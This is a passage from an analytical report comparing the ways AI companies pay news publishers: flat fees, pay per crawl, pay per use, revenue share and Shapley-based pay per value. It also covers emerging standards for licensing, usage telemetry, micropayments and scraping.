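Other companies have been more open than Microsoft about how they charge for articles, so the main methods can be compared. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes a guide to four of them, published on 2 November 2026 by Prebid.org, the organization behind widely used software for auctioning online advertisements. The four are pay per access, pay per use, revenue share and the direct deal, for which AI companies have mostly paid a flat fee. Several companies are also trying pay per value, which ties the payment to how much an article contributed to an answer.

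| Method | What triggers payment | Who sets the price | Who can check the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | The contract | Both sides, by negotiation | Nobody needs to |
| Pay per access | A crawler fetches a page | Usually the publisher | Both sides, from their own records |
| Pay per use | An AI product uses the article | The publisher or the AI company, depending on the service | Mainly the AI company |
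| Revenue share | The AI product earns money | The AI company, by setting the split | Mainly the AI company |
| Pay per value | An answer draws on the article | Whoever chooses the measure of value | Anyone who has the question, the sources and the answer |

### Flat fees

With a flat fee, neither side has to count uses, but both have to guess before signing how much the AI company will use the articles. When the marketplace company TollBit was starting out, it looked into how AI companies valued such deals and found that they struggled to predict which sources they would need and how often, according to Status' *Billing the Bots*. TollBit sells an alternative to flat fees, so it has a reason to stress this problem, but publishers describe it too.

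Newsweek turned down offers in the "low seven figures" for its archive and new articles, according to Digiday's *To beat the AI squeeze, Newsweek is building revenue beyond traffic*. Its chief executive, Dev Pragad, said such a deal would have had "no material impact at all". Newsweek's revenue in its last financial year was $90 million, so an offer of $2 million a year would have added about 2 percent. The New York Times accepted a deal with Amazon that adds a smaller share to its revenue. Newsweek may have been right to refuse, but without a market price neither publisher could tell whether its offer was good.

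### Pay per access

The best-documented service that charges by the page is Pay Per Crawl, which Cloudflare opened to a limited group of testers in July 2025. It was still in closed testing when Prebid's guide came out sixteen months later.

Suppose the regional newspaper with the bridge article uses Cloudflare, whose network passes pages from a website to its visitors. When a crawler requests the article, Cloudflare refuses with the web's standard code for "payment required" and states the price. If the crawler's request includes an agreement to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, and there is no charge if the request fails. Cloudflare then bills the AI company and pays the newspaper monthly, once the paper's earnings pass a minimum, according to Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control*.

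The newspaper sets the price, which must be at least $0.001 per page. It can charge more for some pages than others, let some crawlers in free and block others. But according to Cloudflare's *FAQs*, the basic service charges all paying crawlers the same price. Unless the newspaper writes its own software to vary the price, a company collecting text to train a model pays the same as one answering a single driver's question.

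Pay per access is the easiest method to check. The newspaper can find every paid request in its own server logs, and the AI company receives the exact charge with each page, as Cloudflare's *Crawl pages* explains. Payments are harder to trace, because Cloudflare does not publish the share it keeps, and a publisher has to ask Cloudflare for its balance, which the dashboard doesn't show. Cloudflare also has not named the crawlers that pay.

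At the minimum price of $0.001 a page, a million fetches bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. News Corp's deal with OpenAI is worth about $50 million a year. To earn that much at the minimum price, a publisher would need 50 billion paid fetches a year, or about 137 million a day. At one cent a page, it would still need 5 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Cloudflare, since OpenAI is also paying for training rights and an archive, and part of the payment comes as credits. Still, a publisher cannot replace a large deal by charging a tenth of a cent a page.

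A more serious weakness is that the AI company pays to fetch an article but not to use it afterwards. If its crawler stores a copy of the bridge article, the company can answer ten thousand drivers from that copy for $0.001. Anthony Katsur, who heads the IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, told Digiday that one crawl could hypothetically feed 10,000 or even 50,000 queries. Crawlers do return to pages they have already copied, but according to AdExchanger's *Behind the IAB Tech Lab’s new initiative to deal with AI scraping*, a handful of return visits adds up to little compared with the readers a publisher used to be paid for.

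The count can also be too high. Matthew Conroy of Cloudflare wrote in July 2026 that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit (Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*). Under Pay Per Crawl, an AI company would pay again for each of those visits and get no new content. Cloudflare is studying ways to tell crawlers when they can skip a page, which would save everyone some computing costs but also reduce publishers' income from crawl charges. Even without those signals, a charge per fetch gives AI companies a reason to fetch less and store more. Conroy called crawling "a crude measure of value", and Cloudflare has begun experimenting with payment by use.

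### Pay per use

Unlike Pay Per Crawl, TollBit lets an AI company crawl its copies of publishers' pages for free to find out what is there. The company pays when it takes an article under a licence, according to TollBit's documentation. Of the two standard kinds of licence, the cheaper one lets the company summarise or cite the article, and the more expensive one lets it show the full text to a user.

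Publishers set their own rates, which can vary by page, site section and the article's age. A financial newspaper might charge more for market analysis than for general news, and more in the first 24 hours than afterwards. Newsweek uses TollBit and sets its own fee per use, but neither the fee nor what it earns is public. TollBit's documentation gives a rate of $5 per thousand citations, but only as an illustration. At that rate, ten thousand answers, as in the Yahoo example, would bring in $50, which is 50,000 times as much as a single fetch at Cloudflare's minimum price. Matching News Corp's deal would take 10 billion citations a year.

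The disadvantage is that the publisher cannot see most uses. If the AI company fetches the article through TollBit each time, TollBit records each transaction, and both sides can read the record. But many AI companies prefer to answer from stored copies because it is faster, and TollBit lets them report those uses themselves afterwards. The publisher then has no independent way to check whether the reports are complete.

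The companies also disagree about what counts as a use. Cloudflare's experiment with Ceramic.ai, an AI search company, pays publishers when their content appears in Ceramic's search results. The publisher would presumably still get paid if the software receiving those results ignored the article when writing an answer. In Cloudflare's other experiment, AI agents using You.com pay for a specific piece of premium content when they need it. Neither arrangement had public prices when Cloudflare announced them, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*.

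Cloudflare invited AI companies to "bring their payment models" to its network. Under this arrangement, the AI company designs the payment method and publishers decide whether to join, whereas under Pay Per Crawl the publisher sets a price that the AI company can accept or refuse. Publishers may earn more from payment by use, but they would give up some control over the price.

Publishers and AI companies also start from very different ideas of a reasonable rate. In remarks published by Twipe, a newspaper software company, TollBit described basing the rate on the advertising revenue a publisher loses when a reader does not visit. Suppose the regional newspaper earns $20 from every thousand page views, or two cents a view. An AI assistant may read dozens of pages to answer one question. If it read fifty at two cents each, the answer would cost a dollar, and twenty answers would use up a customer's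 $20 monthly subscription. AI companies told TollBit that they could not pay every publisher at this rate.

They have a point, because a person with the same question would have opened one or two pages instead of fifty, so the fifty publishers together lost perhaps four cents. But nobody knows which of them lost it, and the newspaper whose article answered the question will be unhappy with an equal share of about 0.08 cents.

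TollBit can reduce or cancel the charge for an article when a user clicks through to it from an AI answer, so AI companies that send publishers more readers would pay less. This is meant to restore part of the old exchange with search engines, which used publishers' content and sent them readers in return.

### Revenue share

ProRata's search engine, Gist.ai, avoids unaffordable answers by paying publishers only out of what it earns. It shows advertisements beside its answers and gives half the revenue to the publishers whose articles contributed to them, according to Jonathan Woahn, co-founder of the licensing company Cashmere. If a thousand answers about the bridge brought in $10 from advertisers, ProRata would keep $5 and the publishers would divide the other $5.

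If publishers receive a share of advertising revenue, nobody has to agree on a price for each article, and the AI company never owes more than it has taken in. However, the publisher's income then depends on what advertisers will pay to appear beside each answer. Shops will pay to appear beside an answer about running shoes, but probably nobody will pay to appear beside one about corruption in the city's road department, even though the article behind it cost far more to produce.

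A publisher cannot easily check how much an answer earned or what share of that money it should receive. Only the AI company knows the earnings, so the publisher would need a right to audit the accounts. The 50:50 split sets only the publishers' combined share. According to Prebid's guide, the AI product divides that share using its own measure of each publisher's contribution.

### Pay per value

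Pay per value bases the price on how much an article contributed to the answer and how much the question was worth to the AI company. A question about where to invest, for instance, is worth more than one about the most popular Pokémon. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer of Raptive, which manages advertising for websites, described the model this way in Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* and called it the most complicated model "but by far the best".

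Publishers like the idea because a newspaper could earn more from an exclusive investigation than from a football score that a hundred sites carry. The price could also change with demand. One publishing executive told Digiday that AI agents try to copy one of its annual editorial packages in the first 24 hours. The publisher could get a good price then, the executive said, but probably not a day later.

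The method can also benefit AI companies, which would like to avoid paying much for information they could find anywhere. But they also need to know roughly what they will owe. Kolar, of Microsoft AI, told Digiday that pricing every article and every use separately would make costs unpredictable, and called the pricing in PCM "extremely complex". Davies and Guaglione's *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (2026) reported that Google was expanding a scheme of this kind in September 2026. Some publishers in it received under $1,000, while one earned more than $1 million a year, according to Rijo's *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (2026).

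Whether such differences are fair depends on how the company measures value. Suppose an AI company has $1,000 to divide among three publishers for a month of questions about the bridge. The regional newspaper, a national newspaper and a television station all reported the closing dates. Only the regional newspaper found out why the bridge needed repairs so soon after the last ones. The typical answer gives both the dates and the reason.

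The company could divide the money by citations. In this invented case, the answers cite the national newspaper 500 times, the television station 300 times and the regional newspaper 200 times, perhaps because the software tends to cite well-known names. Or the company could pay for each piece of information, with $500 for the dates and $500 for the reason. The three publishers would share the money for the dates equally, and the regional newspaper would get all the money for the reason.

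| Publisher | Payment by citations | Payment by information |
|---|---|---|
| Regional newspaper | $200 | $667 |
| National newspaper | $500 | $167 |
| Television station | $300 | $167 |

The articles and the pool are the same in both columns, but in the second the regional newspaper earns more than three times as much and the national newspaper earns two thirds less. The second measure also depends on how its parts are weighted, so whoever chooses the measure and the weights effectively sets the prices. If the company decided that drivers care mostly about the dates and assigned $900 of the pool to the dates, the regional newspaper would get $400 and the others $300 each.

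Collective licensing bodies face the same choice. The Internet Licensing Collective, for example, gained its first licensee, Yahoo, in November 2026 (Guaglione, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, 2026). It will need a formula for dividing the fees.

### Can software measure an article's contribution?

Citations are easy to count but are a poor guide to what an answer relied on. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) cites earlier studies that found citations in AI search highly unreliable and easy to manipulate. Patel, Zhou and Fanti sought a better measure using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing the proceeds of joint work.

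The calculation adds the sources one at a time and credits each with what it adds to those already there. A source's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The three publishers in the bridge example can be added in six orders. Each comes first in two of them, so each gets the credit for the dates a third of the time. Only the regional newspaper gives the reason, so it always gets the credit for that. The second column of the table shows the results.

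The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions at once:

- The payments add up to the full value of the answer.
- Sources that contribute equally get equal amounts.
- A source that adds nothing gets nothing.
- The credit for two separate pieces of value is the sum of the credits for each.

A simpler rule is to remove one source at a time and pay it according to how much worse the answer gets without it. In the bridge example, removing any one publisher leaves two others with the dates, so none of the three would be paid for the dates.

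The Shapley value takes a lot of computation. The obvious method is to have the AI write the answer again from every possible combination of sources and grade each version. Six sources have 64 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The grading is also erratic. When Patel and colleagues had a language model grade two answers that meant the same thing to human readers, one averaged 0.3 and the other 1.0 over ten runs. A publisher's income could therefore change because of a difference in wording.

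Their method, MaxShapley, grades smaller things and needs only the original answer. A language model breaks the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a group of sources *I* is then

U(*I*) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max vᵢⱼ, with the maximum taken over the sources *i* in *I*.

Here vᵢⱼ is the score of source *i* on point *j*, and wⱼ is the weight of that point. The method takes the highest score among the available sources on each point, weights it, and adds up the results. Each point's score is then split among the sources. For example, if three sources score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on a point, all three share the first 0.3 equally, the two better ones share the next 0.3, and the best one gets the last 0.3. Their shares are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.55, which add up to 0.9.

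The researchers tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three standard collections, with six possible sources for each question. They compared the sources it ranked highest with those that two people had agreed were relevant. On one collection, MuSiQUE, the overlap was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxShapley processed 5.4 percent as much text as the full calculation, while the best competing shortcut needed 15 times as much text as MaxShapley for similar quality. Its rankings agreed strongly with the full calculation on two collections but only moderately on the third, MS MARCO, whose messier documents are probably more like news pages from the open web.

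The results on cost are encouraging, because a business that pays publishers half a cent per answer can't spend several cents working out how to divide it. The business could also measure a random sample of answers and apply the result to the rest. The method doesn't require access to the inside of the AI model, so an independent auditor could run it if the AI company provided the questions, sources and answers.

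The test shows less about whether the amounts are right. The human judges marked each source only as relevant or not, so high overlap shows that the method found useful sources, but not that the regional newspaper deserves $667 rather than $500. Nobody has a correct amount to compare with. The researchers also gave every key point the same weight, so they did not address whether the dates matter more than the reason.

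For journalism, I would add, the rule that equal sources get equal pay has an awkward consequence.

 

Suppose the national newspaper and the television station rewrite the story about the faulty repairs, and their versions score as well as the original. All three publishers then support every point equally, and the regional newspaper's payment falls from $667 to $333 because the formula doesn't account for who did the reporting. A publisher could also collect more by running the same article on two of its own sites. To prevent both problems, a payment system would have to record who published first and which sites share an owner.

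MaxShapley also gives no extra credit when one source confirms another, although confirmation matters a great deal in news. The paper suggests adding such credit in future work. A rule for this would have to distinguish a reporter who checked the facts independently from one who copied them, and the text alone may not show the difference.

Another idea, raised in connection with the IAB Tech Lab's plans, is to attach identifying tokens to articles. According to Digiday, if an answer drew on three publishers, the tokens could show which ones and make it easy to split the payment. Tokens might well determine who gets a share, but the companies would still have to decide the size of each share.

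### What a standard could fix

Publishers and AI companies could agree on a unit of use without agreeing on a price. In online advertising, for example, sites sell ad views by the thousand at very different rates. For AI, the unit might be one answer, shown to one user, that draws on the article. The definition would have to cover harder cases, such as an article that the software reads but does not cite, or an agent that runs dozens of searches for one question.

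They could also agree on what a usage report contains, such as the article, the time, the type of use and the charge. The IAB Tech Lab has proposed stating prices in the "payment required" reply and signing usage logs so that later changes can be detected, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab launches content monetization protocols for AI working group*. Signing a log would not show whether the AI company recorded every use. Still, with a common unit and report, a publisher could compare offers from two marketplaces, which is nearly impossible when one pays per fetch and the other per search result.

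A common price is much less likely. TollBit acknowledges that a citation has no established fair market value, and thinks that today's fixed rates may eventually become minimum bids in auctions. Even a mature market would probably price a recipe and an investigation differently. An AI company that finds one pancake recipe too expensive can use another, so the price of each will stay low. An investigation may have no substitute, at least until other newspapers report its findings.

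The recipe may still earn more than the bridge investigation. Suppose people ask for the recipe 100,000 times a year and the publisher gets $0.005 each time, for a total of $500. The investigation cost $50,000 and is used in 2,000 answers. At the same rate it earns $10, and the newspaper would have to charge $25 per answer to recover its cost. Hardly any driver's question is worth that much to an AI company. Even if pay per value raised the investigation's rate a hundredfold, the newspaper would get only $1,000 and would have to fund most of the work from subscriptions, advertising or a flat fee.

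## Can permissions, usage records and payments be standardized?

Suppose the delivery company's route-planning assistant requests the regional newspaper's article about the bridge. The two businesses have never dealt with each other, and nobody at either one will review the request. Their computers have to establish who is asking, what the buyer may do with the article, how the buyer will pay, and how often the buyer has used the article.

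In February, Digiday argued that marketplaces would struggle if every deal needed its own terms, and that shared standards would let them grow. Several groups have been writing such standards, but most have made more progress writing them than getting anyone to use them.

### Who is asking

A crawler gives its name with each request, but anyone can write a program that uses the name GPTBot. Web Bot Auth lets websites detect impostors through digital signatures. The crawler's operator signs each request with a secret key that impostors don't have, and the website checks the signature against the operator's public key.

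AWS accepts these signatures in the charging feature it launched in June 2026. The newspaper can use the feature to set one price for verified search crawlers and another for unverified programs or crawlers collecting text for training. AWS calls this pricing by "agent identity and intent", but a signature proves only identity. If a company signs a request as its search crawler, the newspaper still has to trust the company not to train on the page.

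### What the buyer may do

A robots.txt file can ask a crawler to stay out of part of a site, but it can't offer a page for use in answers at half a cent each while refusing it for training. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) tries to make such terms possible. A publisher adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a licence file, which the crawler should read before it copies anything. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* came out in December 2025, and its editors included people from Yahoo, Condé Nast, Ziff Davis and Fastly.

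Software has to read the file, so it uses a fixed set of terms. In plain English, the newspaper's licence might look like this:

- **Covers:** every page in the news section
- **Allows:** ordinary search, and use as input for AI answers
- **Forbids:** training
- **Price:** $0.005 each time an article contributes to an AI answer
- **Condition:** the buyer reports each use

If two rules overlap, the narrower one applies, so the newspaper could allow training on most of its site but forbid it on its investigative articles. If rules of equal scope contradict each other, the ban applies. A licence with no price counts as free, even if the newspaper left the price out by mistake.

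RSL's definition of search covers links and short excerpts but not AI summaries, so in theory a newspaper can stay in Google's list of links and refuse to appear in AI Overviews.

The file is less suited to prices that change quickly. A crawler may rely on it for 30 days before checking it again, unless the publisher sets a different period, which must be at least one day. A publisher that wants to charge more in the first 24 hours after publication would do better to quote the price when the request arrives, which RSL also allows.

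Like robots.txt, RSL does not itself block crawlers. The required part of the standard covers only how publishers state their terms and how crawlers find them. The parts for issuing licences, checking that a crawler has one and encrypting articles are optional. A company that ignores the file will still get the page unless the newspaper's server or network refuses the request. The file might help the newspaper in court, because the company could not easily claim it did not know the terms, but posting terms does not mean the company agreed to them.

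RSL could save a lot of negotiation because thousands of publishers can use the same standard licence, and an AI company that accepts it once gets access to everything it covers. This also suits the collective that grew out of RSL.

RSL's *The content rights standard for the Internet* lists Cloudflare, Akamai, Reddit, People Inc., Vox Media and Yahoo among the standard's supporters, but far fewer news sites seem to use it. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, looked for RSL licences in the robots.txt files of 502 publishers. As of about July 2026, IPTC's *RSL — License* shows two, Bild in Germany and The Guardian in Britain. The count may be somewhat low because publishers can also attach a licence to individual pages or news feeds.

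### Making an agreement before the crawl

RSL lets a publisher post terms for any crawler to find. The IAB Tech Lab's Content Monetization Protocols (CoMP) focus more on agreements between a particular seller and buyer. They give publishers and marketplaces a standard way to tell AI systems what content they offer and to ensure commercial terms are in place (IAB Tech Lab, 2026). Under CoMP, an AI company would need an agreement before crawling or using any content, according to PPC Land (2026).

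In the bridge example, a marketplace could describe the newspaper's archive in CoMP's format. The delivery company's software would read the description, but it would fetch the article only after the two sides agreed on terms. The Tech Lab's earlier proposals also covered signed usage logs.

The Tech Lab opened version 1.0 for public comment from 10 March to 9 April 2026. Around June, a directory entry, *IAB Tech Lab CoMP*, still described the standard as in progress, unsettled and not widely deployed. No final version appears to have been published since. A marketplace that adopted CoMP in late 2026 would probably have to build on a draft, and the protocol would not affect crawlers whose operators had not adopted it.

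### How the money moves

The most familiar arrangement uses a merchant of record, a company that bills the buyer and pays the seller. Cloudflare is the merchant of record for Pay Per Crawl, as Rijo explained. If the delivery company's assistant reads articles from four hundred newspapers, the company gets one bill from Cloudflare instead of four hundred. A merchant of record usually handles sales tax and refunds too, but the newspaper then depends on it for its money and its payment records.

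The other method, x402, lets a program pay for a single web request even if its owner has no account with the seller. It is named after 402, the web's code for "payment required". AWS's *AI traffic monetization* describes how a sale works:

1. The assistant requests the bridge article.
2. AWS's firewall replies with the price and the payment networks it accepts.
3. The assistant sends a signed authorization to pay.
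4. AWS checks the authorization, fetches the article, has an outside company settle the payment, and delivers the article.

The outside company is Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens that their issuers tie to the value of an ordinary currency, here mainly the US dollar. Cloudflare also supports x402, and payments in both companies' systems settle in under a second, according to InfoQ (2026).

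Card payments usually carry a fixed fee of several cents or more, which rules out selling one article for half a cent. Coinbase says a stablecoin transaction costs "less than a fraction of a cent", which is cheap but too vague to show whether the smallest sales make sense. Cloudflare's minimum price for a page is a tenth of a cent, so a transaction fee of that size would take the entire payment.

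AWS charges nothing for the feature beyond its normal firewall prices, which fits the view that it wants cloud business more than commissions on articles. But at launch it paid publishers only in stablecoins, and many small newspapers have no wallet to receive them. AWS said that payouts to ordinary accounts through the payment company Stripe were "coming soon". If the money goes straight from buyer to seller, the newspaper presumably has to handle tax and refunds itself.

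Coinbase handed the x402 payment protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in April 2026. The new foundation's members include AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic, so at least one leading AI developer has backed the protocol. Anthropic's membership is only weak evidence that it is willing to pay for news, since AI agents can also use x402 to buy data or software services.

Like Pay Per Crawl, x402 charges only for the fetch, so its payment records do not cover later answers from a stored copy.

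### How often the buyer used the article

On 26 February 2026, the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph announced a coalition to address this problem, called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR). Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, had called for a "NATO for news" the year before, according to *UK news giants form ‘NATO for news’ group to control AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026).

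The publisher coalition SPUR grew quickly. The Belgian group Mediahuis joined the founders, and almost 20 more publishers followed in June. The Associated Press joined in July. In October more than 40 others signed up, including The New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) put the membership at more than 80, in over 20 countries. The owner of the Daily Mail joined the board in November (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*).

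SPUR's main product so far is the Content Telemetry Standard, a common format in which AI companies can report what they do with an article. SPUR published a draft on 12 June and version 1.0 on 2 October. Version 1.0 has stronger privacy protections and also covers images, video and audio. SPUR does not sell articles or negotiate fees. Douglas McCabe, The Guardian's chief strategy officer, said SPUR was not arguing for collective licensing, which he thought would "minimise the outcome", according to *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026).

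The standard divides use into five events. The table below shows invented counts for one month of questions about the bridge. The last column shows what the newspaper would earn at half a cent per event.

| Event | What happened | Count | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The assistant pulled up the article | 12,000 | $60.00 |
| Grounded | The text went into the material for an answer | 10,000 | $50.00 |
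| Cited | The answer credited the newspaper | 6,000 | $30.00 |
| Displayed | A driver saw the credit or an excerpt | 5,000 | $25.00 |
| Engaged | A driver clicked or otherwise responded | 300 | $1.50 |

The newspaper's server might have recorded only one visit that month, because the assistant retrieved the article from a stored copy all the other times. The standard also counts those retrievals.

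SPUR's format leaves open which event a buyer should pay for. David Buttle, the consultant who helped design it, wants payment to depend on how often an article both goes into an answer and reaches a user in a way that could replace a visit to the publisher's site. In this example, that would be at most $25, the payment for displayed articles. An AI company could reasonably prefer to pay only for clicks, which would cost it $1.50. The two sides can at least use the format to argue over the same figures. Alex Springer, SPUR's technical lead, described the data as a starting point for licensing talks (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*).

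A publisher can also make reporting a condition of its RSL licence. The licence then refers to the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, a set of rules first issued as a preview. These rules require a company to report each event, as it happens, to an address the publisher chooses. A buyer that cannot do this has no licence under RSL.

Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, which has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, questioned how SPUR could help a company that already deals directly with the platforms. He is probably right that usage data would change little while his guaranteed payments last. It would matter when the deals come up for renewal, because without it only the AI companies will know how much they relied on Le Monde. Buttle saw the same problem when he worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI. He told the journalist Ulrike Langer, who writes a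 newsletter about AI in the media, that such early agreements were not built around usage data.

### Who can check the reports?

A fetch from the newspaper's own website is fairly easy to check because several parties can report it. According to the *Glossary* of OpenAttribution, a project built on the same kind of events, these include the publisher's server, a network such as Cloudflare, a marketplace and the AI agent. If Cloudflare records twelve fetches and the AI company reports nine, the newspaper knows something is wrong.

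Everything after that happens inside the AI company's systems. In July, Langer pointed out that, by the draft's own account, four of the five events had no independent observer. Digital signatures prove only who sent a report, so they don't solve this problem.

Buttle proposes that publishers write audit rights into their contracts and that intermediaries do the checking. He compares this with online advertising, where fraud fell as independent verification became normal. The comparison is encouraging, but in advertising the websites selling the views reported the number, and the advertisers buying them had both a reason to doubt it and the money to have it checked. AI companies would be counting their own purchases, so publishers would be the ones with reason to doubt the count, and most of them have much less money to check it. They would probably need to share the cost of an auditor.

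A newspaper could check some of this itself. If it asks the assistant 200 questions about the faulty bridge repairs and sees its article credited in 150 answers, but receives only 110 matching citation reports, the company is underreporting. This works only if the company reports each citation separately and promptly, as SPUR's profile requires, because a monthly total would hide the gap.

An auditor cannot use test questions to detect an answer that relies on an article without showing any sign of it. The auditor would need the AI company's internal logs, and The New York Times has had to seek OpenAI's logs through the courts.

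Academic publishing also has common rules for counting use, maintained by an organization called COUNTER. *AI best practice phase two* (Mellins-Cohen, 2026) announced updated guidance on AI in October. But academic publishers usually run the websites where people read their journals, so they can count the use themselves and report it to the libraries that pay. News publishers can't directly see how their content is used inside ChatGPT or Copilot.

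SPUR scheduled a technical committee on "auditing and evidencing" for 15 October. Meanwhile, according to Springer, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have started introducing their own kinds of usage reporting. Any figures are better than none, but publishers may be unable to compare the three companies' figures or check them.

### Have the marketplaces adopted any of this?

Cloudflare opened Pay Per Crawl to testers and Microsoft began its PCM pilot before RSL 1.0 or SPUR existed, so a company can start a marketplace without shared standards. The standards matter more to a publisher that wants to sell through several marketplaces, or to a buyer that wants to combine articles from them.

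| Standard | What it covers | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Who is asking | AWS accepts it for per-request charging |
| RSL | Permitted uses and prices | Cloudflare and Yahoo support it; IPTC found it on two of 502 news sites |
| CoMP | Agreement before crawling | Apparently still a draft |
| SPUR telemetry | Usage reports | TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS plan to build it in; no AI company is known to have committed |
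| x402 | Payment per request | Cloudflare and AWS offer it |

Payment has come furthest, probably because Cloudflare and AWS could build it into their own networks without waiting for AI companies. Usage reporting depends on those companies, because TollBit can adopt SPUR's format but cannot see what happens to content inside a chatbot. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* called getting AI companies to take part the hardest part of the project. SPUR invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed by early October.

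It is unclear whether PCM can read RSL terms. Microsoft's announcement did not mention RSL, and the company did not immediately reply when The Verge asked for more details, according to TechBriefly. If PCM does not read them, a publisher such as People Inc., which supports RSL and sells through PCM, has to maintain its terms in two places, and they could conflict. For example, an RSL file might ban all AI use of an article that the publisher has licensed to Copilot through PCM. The signed contract would presumably prevail, but an outside developer's software would have no way to detect it.

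Microsoft sent people to a workshop in London to comment on SPUR's draft. The Associated Press sits on SPUR's board and sells through PCM, so it is well placed to ask Microsoft for reports in SPUR's format.

The standards conflict less than their number suggests. RSL can require x402 for payment and SPUR's format for reporting, so the three could work together in a single sale. CoMP mostly covers what happens before a crawl and SPUR what happens afterwards. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, also found less duplication than one might expect between the W3C and the IETF, two of the main bodies that set web and internet standards.

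RSL and CoMP overlap, since both specify whether a machine may use a page and on what terms. They could come to define the same words differently. If "search" excluded AI summaries in one standard and included them in the other, a publisher that allowed search in both would have given contradictory permissions for AI Overviews.

Digiday's claim therefore seems right about the cost of doing business, but standards alone will not bring in buyers. In *Controlling the Machines*, Sweeting (2026) compared SPUR with the film studios' control of the DVD. The studios controlled the licence for the discs' encryption, and manufacturers had to accept their technical rules because a player that could not read Hollywood's films would have been hard to sell. But an AI company can already get a great deal of journalism without adopting SPUR's format or reading an RSL file.

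Sweeting suggested that the risk of being sued could give AI companies a reason to adopt the standards, and thought government mandates less promising. Even so, in October seven publisher groups backed SPUR's standard and asked the EU and Canada to commit, at their Montreal summit, to monitoring AI's use of news (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). Buttle expects more from the courts. He told Langer that if a US court ruled that grounding on unlicensed articles infringes copyright, the ruling would probably "force a licensing market into existence".

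## Will AI companies buy what they can scrape for free?

An AI company that wants the bridge article can send a crawler to the newspaper's site, buy a copy from a firm that has already scraped it, or pay the newspaper for a licence. The newspaper earns money only from the licence. The marketplaces therefore depend on buyers who will pay publishers for articles they can usually get without permission.

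### How much scraping there is

Most of the public figures on scraping come from companies that sell protection against it, and so have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. TollBit monitors bots on publishers' sites and sells licences, and DataDome blocks unwanted bots for businesses.

In the last months of 2025, TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, up from one for every 200 at the start of the year, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. Between the second and fourth quarters, crawling for training fell by about 15 percent, while fetches for grounding rose by about 33 percent. Overall AI scraping grew 29 percent in the third quarter and another 20 percent in the fourth, Digiday reported, which comes to about 55 percent in six months. The growth in grounding at least favors publishers, because Microsoft's marketplace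 sells content for that use.

According to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that roughly 15 percent of the page-fetching agents it identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 had reached pages that robots.txt disallowed. The figure counts agents rather than visits, so it doesn't show how many pages they took. OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply when a user's question prompts the fetch, so some of these agents were following their operators' published policies.

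DataDome's *AI Agent Traffic Surged 45% in Q2* (2026) gives larger numbers. DataDome's network handled 17.7 billion requests from AI agents in the second quarter of 2026, up 45 percent from 12.2 billion in the first. The data come from more than 400 large businesses, according to DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026). Not all of them are publishers, so the total includes requests that copy no journalism, such as those from an agent logging in to a shop to order shoes. Another DataDome report, cited by Pachal, found that scraping had grown 185 percent in a year. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAN Security, a third firm, put the growth of scraper traffic at 597 percent. The firms probably watch different sites and define scraping differently. They agree that it is growing quickly, but no single percentage is reliable enough to base a business plan on.

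A test by DataDome is more informative because it did not depend on who the company's customers were. DataDome sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3 percent of the sites let all ten through. Only 2.4 percent had full protection (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). A newspaper that cannot keep a crawler out has little hope of charging the company that runs it, though news sites may be better protected than popular sites in general, which made up this sample.

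In September 2026, more than 300 publishing executives also went to Washington to press Congress for a law against bots that scrape without permission, according to *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’* (Guaglione, 2026).

TollBit's chief executive told Digiday that the growth in scraping was also an opportunity, because it showed rising demand for web content. Scraping does show demand for content that is free, but some AI companies might stop using that content if they had to pay for it.

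### The firms that resell scraped pages

The web-scraping business, which publishers dislike, is better evidence that someone will pay for content. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape the web on a large scale and sell the results. Their customers include AI companies, advertising agencies, investment firms and even other publishers, according to Pachal. He cites an estimate of about $1 billion for this market, from a report by Matthew Scott Goldstein on the scraper economy. The figure has been relayed through several sources, so it is useful only as a rough guide. Very little of the money reaches the newsrooms that produced the material.

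The customers pay because crawling requires someone to find the right pages, get past any defences, strip out the menus and advertisements, and notice when an article changes. A delivery company that wants its assistant to know about road closures would rather pay a reseller than hire engineers to do this. A publisher therefore competes with the reseller's price, which is low but above zero.

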